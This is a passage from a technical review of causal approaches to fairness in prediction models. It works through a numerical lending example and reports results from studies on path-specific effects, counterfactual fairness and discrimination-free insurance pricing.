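*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) adjusts for such confounding by reweighting people. In the lender's case, this would give extra weight to applicants whose race is unusual for their neighbourhood, so that every neighbourhood has the same racial make-up in the weighted data. Comparing predictions across neighbourhoods then approximates intervening on neighbourhood, and the penalty applies to the differences that remain. The method requires the intervened variable to be discrete, such as district, and the graph to include every confounder.

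In Chikahara's smallest linear simulations, which had 15 variables, a model with all inputs had a root mean squared error of 0.52 and an unfairness of 0.259. Deleting the sensitive attributes raised the error to 0.77 and lowered the unfairness to 0.071. The new method had an error of 0.64 and an unfairness of 0.060. Its advantage over deletion is clearer in accuracy, because the difference in unfairness is small compared with the variation across the 20 simulated datasets.

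Chikahara also compared methods on three real datasets: Adult, German credit records, and OULAD, which covers students at the Open University in Britain. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the unfairness.

| Method | Adult | German credit | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.874 / 0.030 | 0.762 / 0.173 | 0.697 / 0.061 |
| Sensitive attributes deleted | 0.805 / 0.018 | 0.695 / 0.101 | 0.654 / 0.004 |
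| Zuo and colleagues' penalty | 0.812 / 0.015 | 0.756 / 0.082 | 0.641 / 0.005 |
| Chikahara's penalty | 0.829 / 0.014 | 0.760 / 0.065 | 0.660 / 0.001 |
| Only inputs the attributes do not affect | 0.709 / 0 | 0.582 / 0 | 0.628 / 0 |

On the German credit data, deletion removed about 40% of the unfairness, while Chikahara's penalty removed over 60% and left the average AUC almost unchanged. Using only unaffected inputs removed all of it, but the resulting model was not much better than chance. On OULAD, deletion removed more than 90%, leaving little to cancel.

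Nobody knows the true causal effects in these datasets, so Chikahara had to measure unfairness using causal graphs from earlier studies. The simulations don't have this problem because their true equations are known. They are also closer to the lender's situation, since the sensitive variables are placed at random in the graph and can have causes of their own.

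## Removing selected causal paths and comparing counterfactual individuals

Race can still affect the prediction by every other route after the neighbourhood's influence is cancelled. An analyst who objects to the influence of race itself can instead specify which causal paths from race to the prediction are unfair and remove the effect along them, called a *path-specific effect*. Which paths are unfair depends on the setting. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) suggest that a fitness test may be a fair path from gender to a hiring decision in construction, but not in accounting.

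### Switching off one path

Suppose the lender predicts from credit history (X) alone. Race (A) then affects the prediction (R) along two paths, A → P → X → R, which passes through neighbourhood (P), and A → X → R. To measure the effect of the first path, one has to give race two values at once, a new value for its arrow into neighbourhood and the old value for its arrow into credit history. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to separating the effects of smoke and nicotine, since smoking exposes people to both but a nicotine patch delivers only nicotine.

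X(a, P(a′)) denotes the credit history a person would have if race took the value a along the direct arrow and their neighbourhood were the one they would have had under a′. In the numerical model, X(0, P(0)) averages 0 and X(0, P(1)) averages 0.5, so changing race from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to credit history through neighbourhood. It also adds 1 directly. For the predictor 2.29X, the effects are 1.14 through neighbourhood and 2.29 directly, for a total of 3.43.

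This predictor's proxy effect is also 1.14, but only because raising A by one point raises P by exactly one point here. If race did not affect where people lived, it would have no effect through neighbourhood, but changing a person's neighbourhood would still change the prediction by the same amount.

Nobody ever observes X(0, P(1)). Its average can still be computed from ordinary data if no hidden common cause links race, neighbourhood and credit history:

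E[X(a′, P(a))] = Σₚ E[X | A = a′, P = p] · Pr(P = p | A = a)

With two racial groups, the analyst would find the average credit history of White people in each neighbourhood, then average those figures, weighting each neighbourhood by the share of all Black people who live there. Comparing the result with the actual White average gives the effect of the path through neighbourhood.

Some path-specific effects are out of reach even without hidden causes. Suppose the lender also uses neighbourhood as an input, accepts the path A → P → R and objects only to A → P → X → R. Neighbourhood would then have to respond to the change in race when it acts on credit history, and not respond when it acts on the prediction. No one lives in two neighbourhoods at once, so the data do not show how the two would combine. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and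 Indirect Discrimination*, use the established name for such a variable, a "recanting witness". The effect is then unidentifiable, which, as Makhlouf and colleagues explain, means that two causal models can share a graph and fit the same data but disagree about its size. (With a linear predictor the problem disappears, because only the averages matter and they simply add.)

### Constrained fitting

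Nabi and Shpitser imagine a "fair world" that resembles ours as closely as possible, except that the unfair paths have little or no effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the unfair paths, check that the data identify their combined effect, and pick an estimator for it.
2. Set bounds on the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome they use an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect.
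3. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, but consider only parameters that keep the estimated effect within the bounds.
4. Predict for new people from the variables whose distribution the constraint left alone, and average over the rest.

The last step is necessary because new applicants come from the real world rather than the fair one, and their features still contain the unfair effect. But it also discards information about the applicant. If the lender objects to the path through neighbourhood, it has to average over both neighbourhood and credit history, and the only information it still uses about the applicant is race. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) returns to this problem.

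Nabi and Shpitser tested the method by predicting reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. They accepted race's influence through prior convictions and objected only to the direct path, along which being Black rather than White multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this direct effect lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race lowered it to 64.0%. They also estimated a direct effect of 2.1 for the COMPAS score itself, but that figure is much less reliable because they had to approximate the proprietary model.

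Constraining only the direct path can increase the protected attribute's effect along other paths. Nabi and Shpitser point out that in a linear model, removing the direct effect amounts to dropping the protected attribute from the regression. In the numerical model, this gives 2X + 0.5P, which has three times the proxy effect of the predictor that used race.

On Adult, the census dataset with income as the outcome, Nabi and Shpitser objected to the direct path from gender and to every path through marital status. Together these paths multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 for men. Bringing this ratio within the bounds cut accuracy from 82% to 72%, which is below the 74% that Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, report for a dummy classifier on the same data. Dropping gender kept accuracy at 82% but, by Nabi and Shpitser's definition, did not remove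 the discrimination.

Later work such as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps this definition of unfairness and minimises prediction error subject to a limit on the unfair effect.

### Repairing the training data

Zhang and colleagues change the data before anyone trains a model. An algorithm learns a causal graph from the records. The analyst names the protected attribute, the decision and any "redlining attributes", such as zip code, that should not carry the protected attribute's influence on the decision. The program then computes the effect along the direct arrow and along all paths through the redlining attributes, and reports discrimination if either effect exceeds a threshold, here 5 percentage points.

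To repair the data, a second algorithm alters only the table that gives the probability of each decision for every combination of its direct causes. It minimizes the change to the overall distribution while bringing both effects within the threshold, then generates a new dataset from the modified distribution. Zhang and colleagues applied this to Adult and to the 2001 Dutch census, with sex as the protected attribute and marital status as the redlining attribute. Effects are in percentage points.

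| | Adult (income) | Dutch census (occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 65,123 | 60,421 |
| Direct effect, before and after | 2.5, 1.3 | 22.0, 5.0 |
| Effect through marital status, before and after | 17.5, 4.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The repair stops once it reaches the threshold, so up to 5 points of each effect can remain. Two classifiers trained on repaired Adult data were about 80.5% accurate on untouched test records, and the effect through marital status in their predictions was about 4 points. Another method, which alters the features until they no longer reveal sex, reduced the effect to 5 points in the training data, but it rose again to 17 points in the predictions, probably because the features in the test records had not been altered.

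Nabi and Shpitser make the same complaint about Zhang and colleagues' repair, that it guarantees nothing for new people, who come from the unfair distribution. The complaint seems misplaced here because the repair changes the decision rule, not the features. A classifier that learns the new rule can therefore apply it to real applicants, and the test results support this.

Nabi and Shpitser also object to how Zhang and colleagues handle recanting witnesses, which is by deleting arrows into the decision until the effect becomes identifiable. They call this "redefining success" because the altered model no longer matches reality. They would rather measure the missing variables, put bounds on the effect, or control a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be identified from the data. Their objection is strong when the outcome is a fact about the world, such as whether a defendant reoffended,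 but weaker for a loan decision, because a lender can choose what its decisions depend on.

This method has a different problem for the lender, because the repair can change only the weights on the direct causes of repayment, which are race and credit history in the numerical model. With no weight on neighbourhood to cancel neighbourhood's influence, an exact repair would have to set the weight on credit history to zero.

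### Correcting one person's features

Chiappa and Gillam leave the fitted model as it is and correct each person's features when making a prediction. Take an applicant with A = 1, P = 2 and X = 3, and suppose the lender objects to race's influence through neighbourhood but to nothing else:

1. Infer the noise terms. Since P = A + N_P, N_P is 1. Since X = A + 0.5P + N_X, N_X is also 1.
2. Set race to a baseline, here 0, along the arrow into neighbourhood only, and recompute. The corrected neighbourhood score is 0 + 1 = 1, and the corrected credit history is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.
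3. Predict from the corrected features. The best predictor, X + 3A, now gives 5.5 instead of 6.

The result for every applicant is the same as using X + 2.5A, which has an error of 1.25. The correction subtracts half a point for each point of race, whereas the method of Kilbertus and colleagues does so for each point of neighbourhood. Chiappa and Gillam criticise that method for discarding everything in the proxy, including information unrelated to the protected attribute. Such information accounts for half of the variance of P.

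Under X + 2.5A, moving someone to a neighbourhood one point better still raises their prediction by 0.5. This is acceptable if the lender objected only to race acting through neighbourhood, but not if the lender thinks where people live should have no effect.

Inferring the noise correctly requires the right equations. If the assumed equations leave out a non-linear effect of race, the inferred noise will contain that effect, and so will the "corrected" features computed from it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the noise with latent variables inferred by a neural network, and add a penalty during training if these variables differ between groups.

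They tested this on three datasets. They added artificial discrimination against women to the Berkeley admissions data, which covers 4,526 applicants. A model that used the discriminatory path was 71.6% accurate, compared with 67.9% for an ideal model without it and 67.1% for their method. In the German credit records, they removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, checking accounts and housing. Accuracy was 76% with and without the correction, although the test set had only 300 people.

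On the Adult dataset, with the same unfair paths as Nabi and Shpitser, the correction lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 79.4% after 15,000 training steps, a much smaller loss than constrained fitting caused. After 20,000 steps, however, accuracy had fallen to 74%, the same as a dummy classifier's. Chiappa and Gillam report how far the latent variables differ between men and women but don't report how much of the unfair effect remains in the predictions, so we can't tell whether their method removed as much of it as the constraint did.

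### Counterfactual fairness

If the analyst objects to every path from the protected attribute, the path-specific requirement becomes *counterfactual fairness*, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the idea. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, the prediction has the same distribution as it would have had if that person's protected attribute had been different:

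Pr(R(a) = r | A = a, P = p, X = x) = Pr(R(a′) = r | A = a, P = p, X = x)

R(a′) is the prediction the person would get if A were a′. Both sides condition on the same person's actual race a, neighbourhood p and credit history x. To check a predictor, one infers the person's noise terms, changes A, recomputes all its descendants and compares the predictions. The applicant above has noise terms of 1 and 1. If A had been −1, the neighbourhood score would have been −1 + 1 = 0, and the credit history would have been −1 + 0 + 1 = 0.

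| Predictor | Actual prediction | Had A been −1 | Proxy effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 0.5P | 7 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| X + 2.5A | 5.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2.75(X − 0.5P) | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.375 |
| X − 1.5A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 21.25 |
| X − 0.5P − A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21.5 |

The predictor 2.75(X − 0.5P) has no proxy effect, but its prediction for this applicant would have been very different had their race been different. X − 1.5A, which also satisfied demographic parity, is counterfactually fair because it removes the whole effect of race. It still has a proxy effect of 0.5 because it keeps the part of a person's neighbourhood score that race did not cause. So neither criterion implies the other. The last predictor satisfies both and consists only of the noise in credit history.

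Both counterfactually fair predictors are nearly useless here because race accounts for 90% of the variance in repayment, far more than in any realistic case.

Counterfactual fairness sometimes requires the protected attribute as an input. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race corrects for this and is counterfactually fair. This works only because race has no effect on accidents. If it did, the regression would include that effect in its predictions.

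A predictor that uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute is always counterfactually fair, but there are often few such variables, and the lender has none. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer two options that require stronger assumptions. An analyst can assume there is a hidden variable that the protected attribute does not affect, estimate it, and predict from the estimate. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that each feature equals an effect of the attribute plus noise, and predict from the noise.

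"Counterfactual Fairness" tests two methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, with race and sex as protected attributes. The first method assumes that a hidden variable, a student's "knowledge", affects exam scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. The second predicts exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex and keeps the residuals.

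| Model | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models had 5% to 6% more error. To test the other two models, Kusner and colleagues simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, though somewhat less for the model without race and sex. Changing sex hardly shifted them, because sex had little effect on the scores. The simulation used their own causal model, so it shows how the predictors behave only if that model is right. They acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable.

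The definition also requires changing a person's race, which the interventional criterion for proxies avoids. Kusner and colleagues treat this change as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible, though not all together. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that don't depend on such interventions, and finds on the same law-school data that these criteria can lead to a different choice of model.

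### Policies that every party would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that causal constraints can lead to outcomes that everyone involved considers worse. Their example is a college with limited places that sees each applicant's race and test score. The people with a say in admissions all want more graduates, and differ only in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from an under-represented group. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if they all prefer another policy that fills no more places.

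With these preferences, any policy that isn't dominated must admit the applicants with the best prospects within each group, down to some cutoff for that group. A fairness constraint imposes its own relation between the groups' admissions, and a pair of sensible cutoffs would satisfy it exactly only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for two criteria based on what would happen to applicants if the college admitted them. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could always have had both more graduates and more diversity.

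Counterfactual fairness did worst, because it forced the college to hold a lottery. The proof is short:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance they would have had as members of the other group, over all the test scores they might then have got.
2. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance too.
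3. Everyone in the first group must match an average over the other group, so they also have the highest chance.

If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

The proof assumes that any score was possible. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if changing race moved every applicant's score by the same amount, the college could use cutoffs that differ by that amount. This happens in the numerical model, where a one-unit change in race moves everyone's credit history by 1.5, so X − 1.5A can be fair without being a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare, and race does seem unlikely to affect everyone's credit equally. The lottery result also doesn't apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare people on only some of their features, although policies that satisfy those versions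 are usually still dominated.

The claim that every party would reject these policies is true only of parties who care solely about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks that applicants have a right not to lose a place through the effects of their race, regardless of the effect on either total, might accept the policies. The argument also depends on the recorded outcome being a fair measure, but Kusner and colleagues designed their criterion partly for cases where that outcome is a product of discrimination.

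Kusner and colleagues had accepted in 2017 that fair decisions can be costly. If customers avoid businesses owned by women, a bank that lends without regard to gender will lose money on some of its loans. They hoped that such lending would help more of these businesses succeed and so gradually weaken the prejudice. That effect might justify a dominated policy in the long run, but they offered no evidence that it would occur.

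None of the criteria in the theorems involves intervening on a proxy, so the theorems do not directly apply to a predictor such as 2.75(X − 0.5P).

### Counterfactual fairness by optimal transport

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, avoid the lottery by changing what the counterfactual holds fixed. They assume that each student has an ability, V, that is independent of their group and can be worked out from their features and group. Chance also affects the features, for instance when a noisy neighbour disturbs a student's homework. They compare a student with their counterfactual self by keeping V fixed and redrawing the effects of chance for both the student's actual group and the other one.

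They prove that counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity at each level of ability, which means that predictions for students with the same ability V must have the same distribution in every group. Nilforoshan and colleagues' version redraws the random factors only for the counterfactual individual. If students of a given ability could have any features, that version would forbid a college from using anything but V. The newer definition is weaker and lets a student benefit from doing well for their ability.

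The method corrects the output of an existing model, without retraining it:

1. Estimate each student's ability and sort students into narrow bands.
2. Within a band, find how the student's original prediction ranks among members of their own group.
3. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and replace the student's prediction with the average, weighted by group size.

This is the most accurate fair correction when the original model is ideal and the bands are infinitely narrow. The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The method needs each student's group at prediction time, so a lender that may not ask about race cannot use it. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove a bound on the remaining unfairness, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving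 it takes about eight times as much data.

They tested the method on Black and White students in the law-school data, estimating ability with either Kusner and colleagues' causal model or a neural network. The figures are relative to the uncorrected model, so an unfairness of 1 means no improvement.

| Method | Causal model: error | Causal model: unfairness | Neural network: error | Neural network: unfairness |
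|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| Demographic parity overall | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Optimal transport within bands | 1.054 | 0.009 | 1.002 | 0.2 |

With the causal model, the method removed 99% of the unfairness and was almost as accurate as overall demographic parity. With the neural network, it removed 80%, and overall demographic parity made the unfairness more than 16 times worse. Only the estimate of the students' ability differed between the two cases. Nobody observes ability, so the data can't show which estimate is better. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that bias may persist if the estimate remains entangled with the protected attribute. An "ability" score that partly reflects which schools students could attend would have this flaw, and the method would not detect it because it measures unfairness using the same score.

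## Averaging out the protected attribute in insurance pricing

Economists and actuaries have pursued a narrower aim than counterfactual fairness. They try to stop a model from using other variables as proxies for a protected attribute, without removing the attribute's other effects. To do this, they fit the model with the protected attribute included, then average over its possible values when they make predictions.

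Pope and Sydnor proposed this method for linear regression:

1. Regress the outcome on all the variables, including the protected attribute.
2. To make a prediction, keep the weights from that regression but give everyone the population average of the protected attribute instead of their own value.

In the numerical model, the first step gives X + 3A. Since A averages 0, the second step gives R = X. A regression without race gives 2X + 0.5P, because credit history (X) and neighbourhood (P) act as proxies for race. Averaging restores their weights among people of the same race, which are 1 for credit history and 0 for neighbourhood. The mean squared error rises to 10, from 4 when the lender only deletes race, because the lender no longer has any estimate of A and the whole term 3A becomes error.

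The obvious alternative is to ban contentious variables such as zip codes. Pope and Sydnor say their method can eliminate proxy effects while maintaining accuracy relative to a ban. They illustrate it with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to predict which unemployed people will need help finding work. In the numerical model, the comparison depends on which variables the lender would ban. Banning both neighbourhood and credit history raises the error to 22.5, while banning only neighbourhood gives an error of 4.21 but leaves credit history as a proxy for race.

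### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm and colleagues' *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2021) extends the idea to any kind of model. The insurer first estimates the expected claim for every combination of permitted features and protected attribute, then computes

h(x) = Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · P*(a)

Here X denotes all the permitted inputs, and P* is a fixed distribution of the protected attribute A (the symbol is unrelated to the proxy P). In a linear model, averaging the predictions over P* gives the same result as plugging in the average value of A. In other models the two can differ, so the general method averages the predictions.

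A model that never receives A computes the same sum, except that it weights each group by Pr(A = a | X = x), the probability, implicitly inferred from a person's other features, that they belong to group a. The discrimination-free price replaces that weight with P*(a), which is the same for everyone. In the earlier example, where 90% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants repaid, weighting each race by one half gives a prediction of 80% in both neighbourhoods, instead of 86% and 74%.

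Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, tested the method on 100,000 simulated health insurance policies. Women hold 45% of the policies, 30% of customers smoke, and 80% of the smokers are women. Women make more claims between the ages of 20 and 40, and men make more after 60. Smoking adds only a little. Their equations imply these expected numbers of claims at age 30:

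| | Woman | Man | Gender deleted | Gender averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Non-smoker | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Smoking raises a person's expected claims by 3% to 5%. But when the insurer leaves gender out of its pricing model, smokers pay 36% more than non-smokers, mainly because most smokers are women. Averaging over gender reduces the difference to 4%.

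Averaging makes the price somewhat less accurate. Lindholm and colleagues measure how far each price is from the most accurate one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Over all ages, this divergence is 25% higher with averaging than for the price that leaves out gender.

Supporters of the method hope it will make bans unnecessary. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) presents it as a way to keep postcodes and credit scores in pricing models. Regulators in Washington had by then tried to ban credit scores because the scores might act as proxies for race.

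A similar rule could apply to yes-or-no decisions. In *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2024) proposes that a decision-maker score everyone using the same fixed mixture of group identities and accept those above a threshold. Zhu calls this "mistaken identity" because the decision-maker must treat everyone as belonging to the same blended group. In Zhu's model, discrimination can sustain itself in unfair equilibria. The rule benefits the disadvantaged group in all of these, and under it the system settles only in fair states.

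### When the averaged price is a causal effect

Under some conditions, h(x) also equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set everyone's permitted features to x. The permitted features must not affect the protected attribute A or share any causes with the outcome beyond those that A accounts for. Every combination of x and a must be possible, and P* must be the actual distribution of A in the population.

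This is because setting X from outside gives no information about A, so A keeps its ordinary distribution whatever x is, as in the formula. The numerical model meets these conditions. If someone set every applicant's credit history to 2, repayment would average 2, the same value the averaged predictor gives.

Richman (2023), in *Insurance pricing*, writes that the averaged price removes any dependence between the permitted features and the protected attribute "without requiring further assumptions". This holds for inference, because P*(a) doesn't vary with x whatever the causal graph looks like, but the causal interpretation does need assumptions. For example, if cautious people smoke less and also have fewer accidents, smokers will pay partly for being incautious, and h(x) will overstate the effect of smoking.

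Even when the causal interpretation is right, h(x) describes an intervention on credit history. Raising neighbourhood by one point still raises both credit history and the averaged prediction by 0.5. Averaging removes the mistaken inference, which contributed 1 to the original proxy effect of 1.5, but leaves the 0.5 that neighbourhood transmits through credit history.

A lender that also wants to remove this 0.5 can combine averaging with cancellation. The best predictor that uses race and has no proxy effect is X − 0.5P + 3.5A, and averaging out A leaves X − 0.5P.

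| Predictor | Proxy effect | Total effect of one point of A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 0.5P (race deleted) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2.75(X − 0.5P) (neighbourhood cancelled) | 0 | 2.75 | 7.375 |
| X (race averaged out) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| X − 0.5P (both) | 0 | 1 | 13.5 |

Averaging removes more of the effect of race than cancellation does, even though cancellation brings the proxy effect to zero. After cancellation, the lender refits the remaining weight, and the corrected credit history again acts as a proxy for race. This doesn't happen with averaging because the lender doesn't refit anything.

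### Whether this is the right target

The averaged price seems right if one objects to charging people for what their features suggest about their race or sex but accepts charging them for how those features affect the outcome. Insurers traditionally hold that a premium should equal the expected cost of the risk. If a neighbourhood has many burglaries, its effect on theft claims is part of the risk the insurer is pricing, and there may be nothing to remove. The remaining 0.5 is harder to defend when it represents missed payments that result from where an applicant grew up.

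Averaging does not change the price if, given the permitted features, the expected outcome does not depend on the protected attribute. In an insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, this condition held, and the best price equaled a rating factor correlated with the protected attribute. Averaging therefore does not make prices independent of group membership. In the numerical model, the averaged predictor is credit history, which accounts for 64% of the variance in race.

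Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study how much of this correlation an insurer could remove. They sort customers into classes that each pay one premium and measure how much the classes differ in their mix of protected groups. If there is a limited number of price levels and every customer must pay exactly the price that matches their risk, the classes differ least when the insurer forms one class for each price level. To reduce the differences further, the insurer has to pool customers with different risks, so some premiums no longer match the customer's risk.

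A more practical problem with averaging is that people charged a given price may not cost the insurer that much on average. In the health example, smokers aged 30 pay for 0.47 claims but make 0.56, while non-smokers pay for 0.45 and make 0.41. A competitor that only deleted gender from its data could offer non-smokers a lower price and leave the first insurer with the smokers it undercharges. Lindholm and colleagues list this kind of adverse selection as a question for further study. Insurers would probably find averaging easier to adopt if their competitors had to use it too.

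In lending, averaging also increases the errors that leaving out race creates. The numerical model's predictions are off by three points of repayment for each point of A when race is averaged out, compared with one when the lender leaves out race. Averaging would probably also enlarge the underestimate of Black borrowers' risk that Coots and colleagues found. Whether this is a drawback or the purpose of the method depends on why the groups differ.

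### Choosing the fixed distribution

The most natural choice for P* is the distribution of the protected attribute among the insurer's customers. In the health example, women would get a weight of 0.45. An insurer can choose other weights, as long as it gives no weight to groups that don't occur in its data.

In a linear model without interactions, changing P* changes everyone's price by the same amount. In other models, it can shift costs between customers. If the health insurer gave women a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.45, non-smokers aged 30 would pay about 9% more and those aged 65 about 5% less, because women cost more to insure at 30 and men cost more at 65. So two insurers with identical risk estimates but different customers may quote the same person different prices.

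A regulator might prefer a common reference population, such as everyone who could buy the insurance. Hansen and colleagues allow for this. They evaluate an insurer's finances on its current customers, but evaluate its treatment of protected groups on a population the regulator chooses. They point out that surcharges and rebates that cancel out in one population may not cancel out in another.

Premiums may fail to cover claims even when P* matches the insurer's customers. Suppose the customers divide equally between two postcodes and two groups. Group 1 makes up 80% of the first postcode, and group 2 makes up 80% of the second. Each customer costs 100 a year in claims, except members of group 2 in the second postcode, who cost 200.

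These expensive customers are 40% of the total, so claims average 140 per customer. The averaged price is 100 in the first postcode and 150 in the second, which brings in only 125 per customer. The shortfall arises because averaging treats group 2 as half of the second postcode when it is 80%.

The insurer could multiply every price by 1.12, which gives 112 and 168. It could also choose a different P* to make the totals match, an option that Lindholm and colleagues mention. In this example, P* would have to give group 2 a weight of 0.8, which gives prices of 100 and 180. The insurer would have charged the same prices if it had just deleted group membership. The second correction therefore undoes everything the averaging achieved, even though it satisfies the formula because P* is still the same for everyone. Multiplying all prices by the same number at least preserves the ratio between them.

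The mismatch arises only when group membership is correlated with the permitted features and its effect on claims depends on those features. It can be very small. In the health example, average premiums for customers aged 30 fall short of average claims by less than 0.1%.

### When the insurer does not know the attribute

An insurer can average out an attribute only if it knows the attribute for enough customers to estimate its effect. Many insurers are not allowed to ask about race, and customers may decline to answer. The insurer could train its model only on customers whose attribute it knows, but this wastes the rest of the data.

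Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that learns from both kinds of customer. It takes only the permitted features as inputs and produces:

- an expected claim for each possible value of the attribute
- the probability of each value given the customer's features
- the price without the attribute, which it obtains by weighting the expected claims by the probabilities.

For customers whose attribute is known, training compares all of these with the data. For the others, it compares only the last, the price, with their actual claims. That price depends on both sets of estimates, so these customers still help to improve them. To quote a price to a new customer, the insurer weights the network's expected claims by P*, so it doesn't need to know the customer's attribute.

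The table compares this network with an ordinary one trained only on customers of known gender. Each figure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true averaged price, in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Customers with gender missing | Ordinary network | Multi-task network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 70% at random | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 70%, but 90% of smokers aged 45 or under | 0.93 | 0.38 |

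With complete data, the ordinary network did slightly better, but the multi-task network produced better averaged prices once gender was known for fewer than half the customers. In the last row, young smokers, most of them women, were especially likely to have no recorded gender. Women made up only 40% of the customers of known gender, but the network estimated their share of all customers at 44.9%, which was almost exactly right. Lindholm and colleagues caution that the network can't help if a group, such as elderly women who smoke, is rare among all customers.

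An insurer could also leave the attribute with a trusted third party. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes that this party hold a deliberately unreliable record of it. With two groups, each customer's record shows the true group with probability π and the other group otherwise. Nobody can be sure from the record which group a customer belongs to, but the third party can still estimate how the groups differ.

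Suppose two equally large groups cost 100 and 200 on average, and π is 0.9. Customers recorded in the first group then cost 110 on average, and those recorded in the second cost 190, because each recorded group contains some members of the other. The noise shrinks the gap from 100 to 80. Dividing 80 by 2π − 1, which is 0.8, gives the true gap of 100. Zhang and colleagues build an equivalent correction into model training, so that it works with many kinds of model and with more than two groups.

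The correction is unreliable when π is close to one half. If π is 0.7, the recorded gap is only 40, and the third party has to multiply it by 2.5, which magnifies any sampling error by the same factor. Underestimating π also causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. An analyst who thinks π is 0.65 will estimate a gap of 133 instead of 100, while one who thinks it is 0.75 will estimate 80.

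In tests on 5,000 simulated policies, the estimated prices for each group became only slightly less accurate when π fell from 0.9 to 0.8, but considerably less accurate at 0.7. The final price may lose less accuracy than these tests suggest, because it averages the group estimates, and an error that makes one group's estimate too high and the other's too low will partly cancel.

If nobody knows π, the third party can look for customers whose other features reveal their group almost with certainty, and check how often their recorded group matches. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 1,338 US health insurance records, with sex as the protected attribute. Their reported estimates of π were all too low, which is more harmful than overestimating it. They suggest erring on the high side.

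### Prices that are insensitive to the attribute

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, use a different definition, calling a price discrimination-insensitive if it does not change when the protected attribute is scaled slightly up or down and the customer's other features stay fixed. To find such a price, they adjust the probabilities of different losses as little as possible to make the price's sensitivity to the protected attribute zero. They also require the expected claim for customers with the same permitted features to stay unchanged, so that no set of customers subsidises another.

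This last requirement limits what the method can do about proxies. If an insurer charges exactly the expected claim, the price must remain E[Y | X = x], the same price it would get by deleting the attribute. In the numerical model, that price is 2X + 0.5P, which retains the proxy effect of 1.5. The method can change a price only if the insurer adds a charge for risk on top of the expected claim.

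Miao and Pesenti tested it with a charge of 0.2 times the average of the worst 10% of losses. They simulated 500,000 car insurance policies, treating gender and marital status as protected attributes, and hours driven and the car's value as permitted features. The table gives the average size of the price's sensitivity to each attribute.

| Attributes made insensitive | Gender | Marital status | Total |
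|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 1.39 | 3.07 |
| Gender | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Marital status | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.64 |

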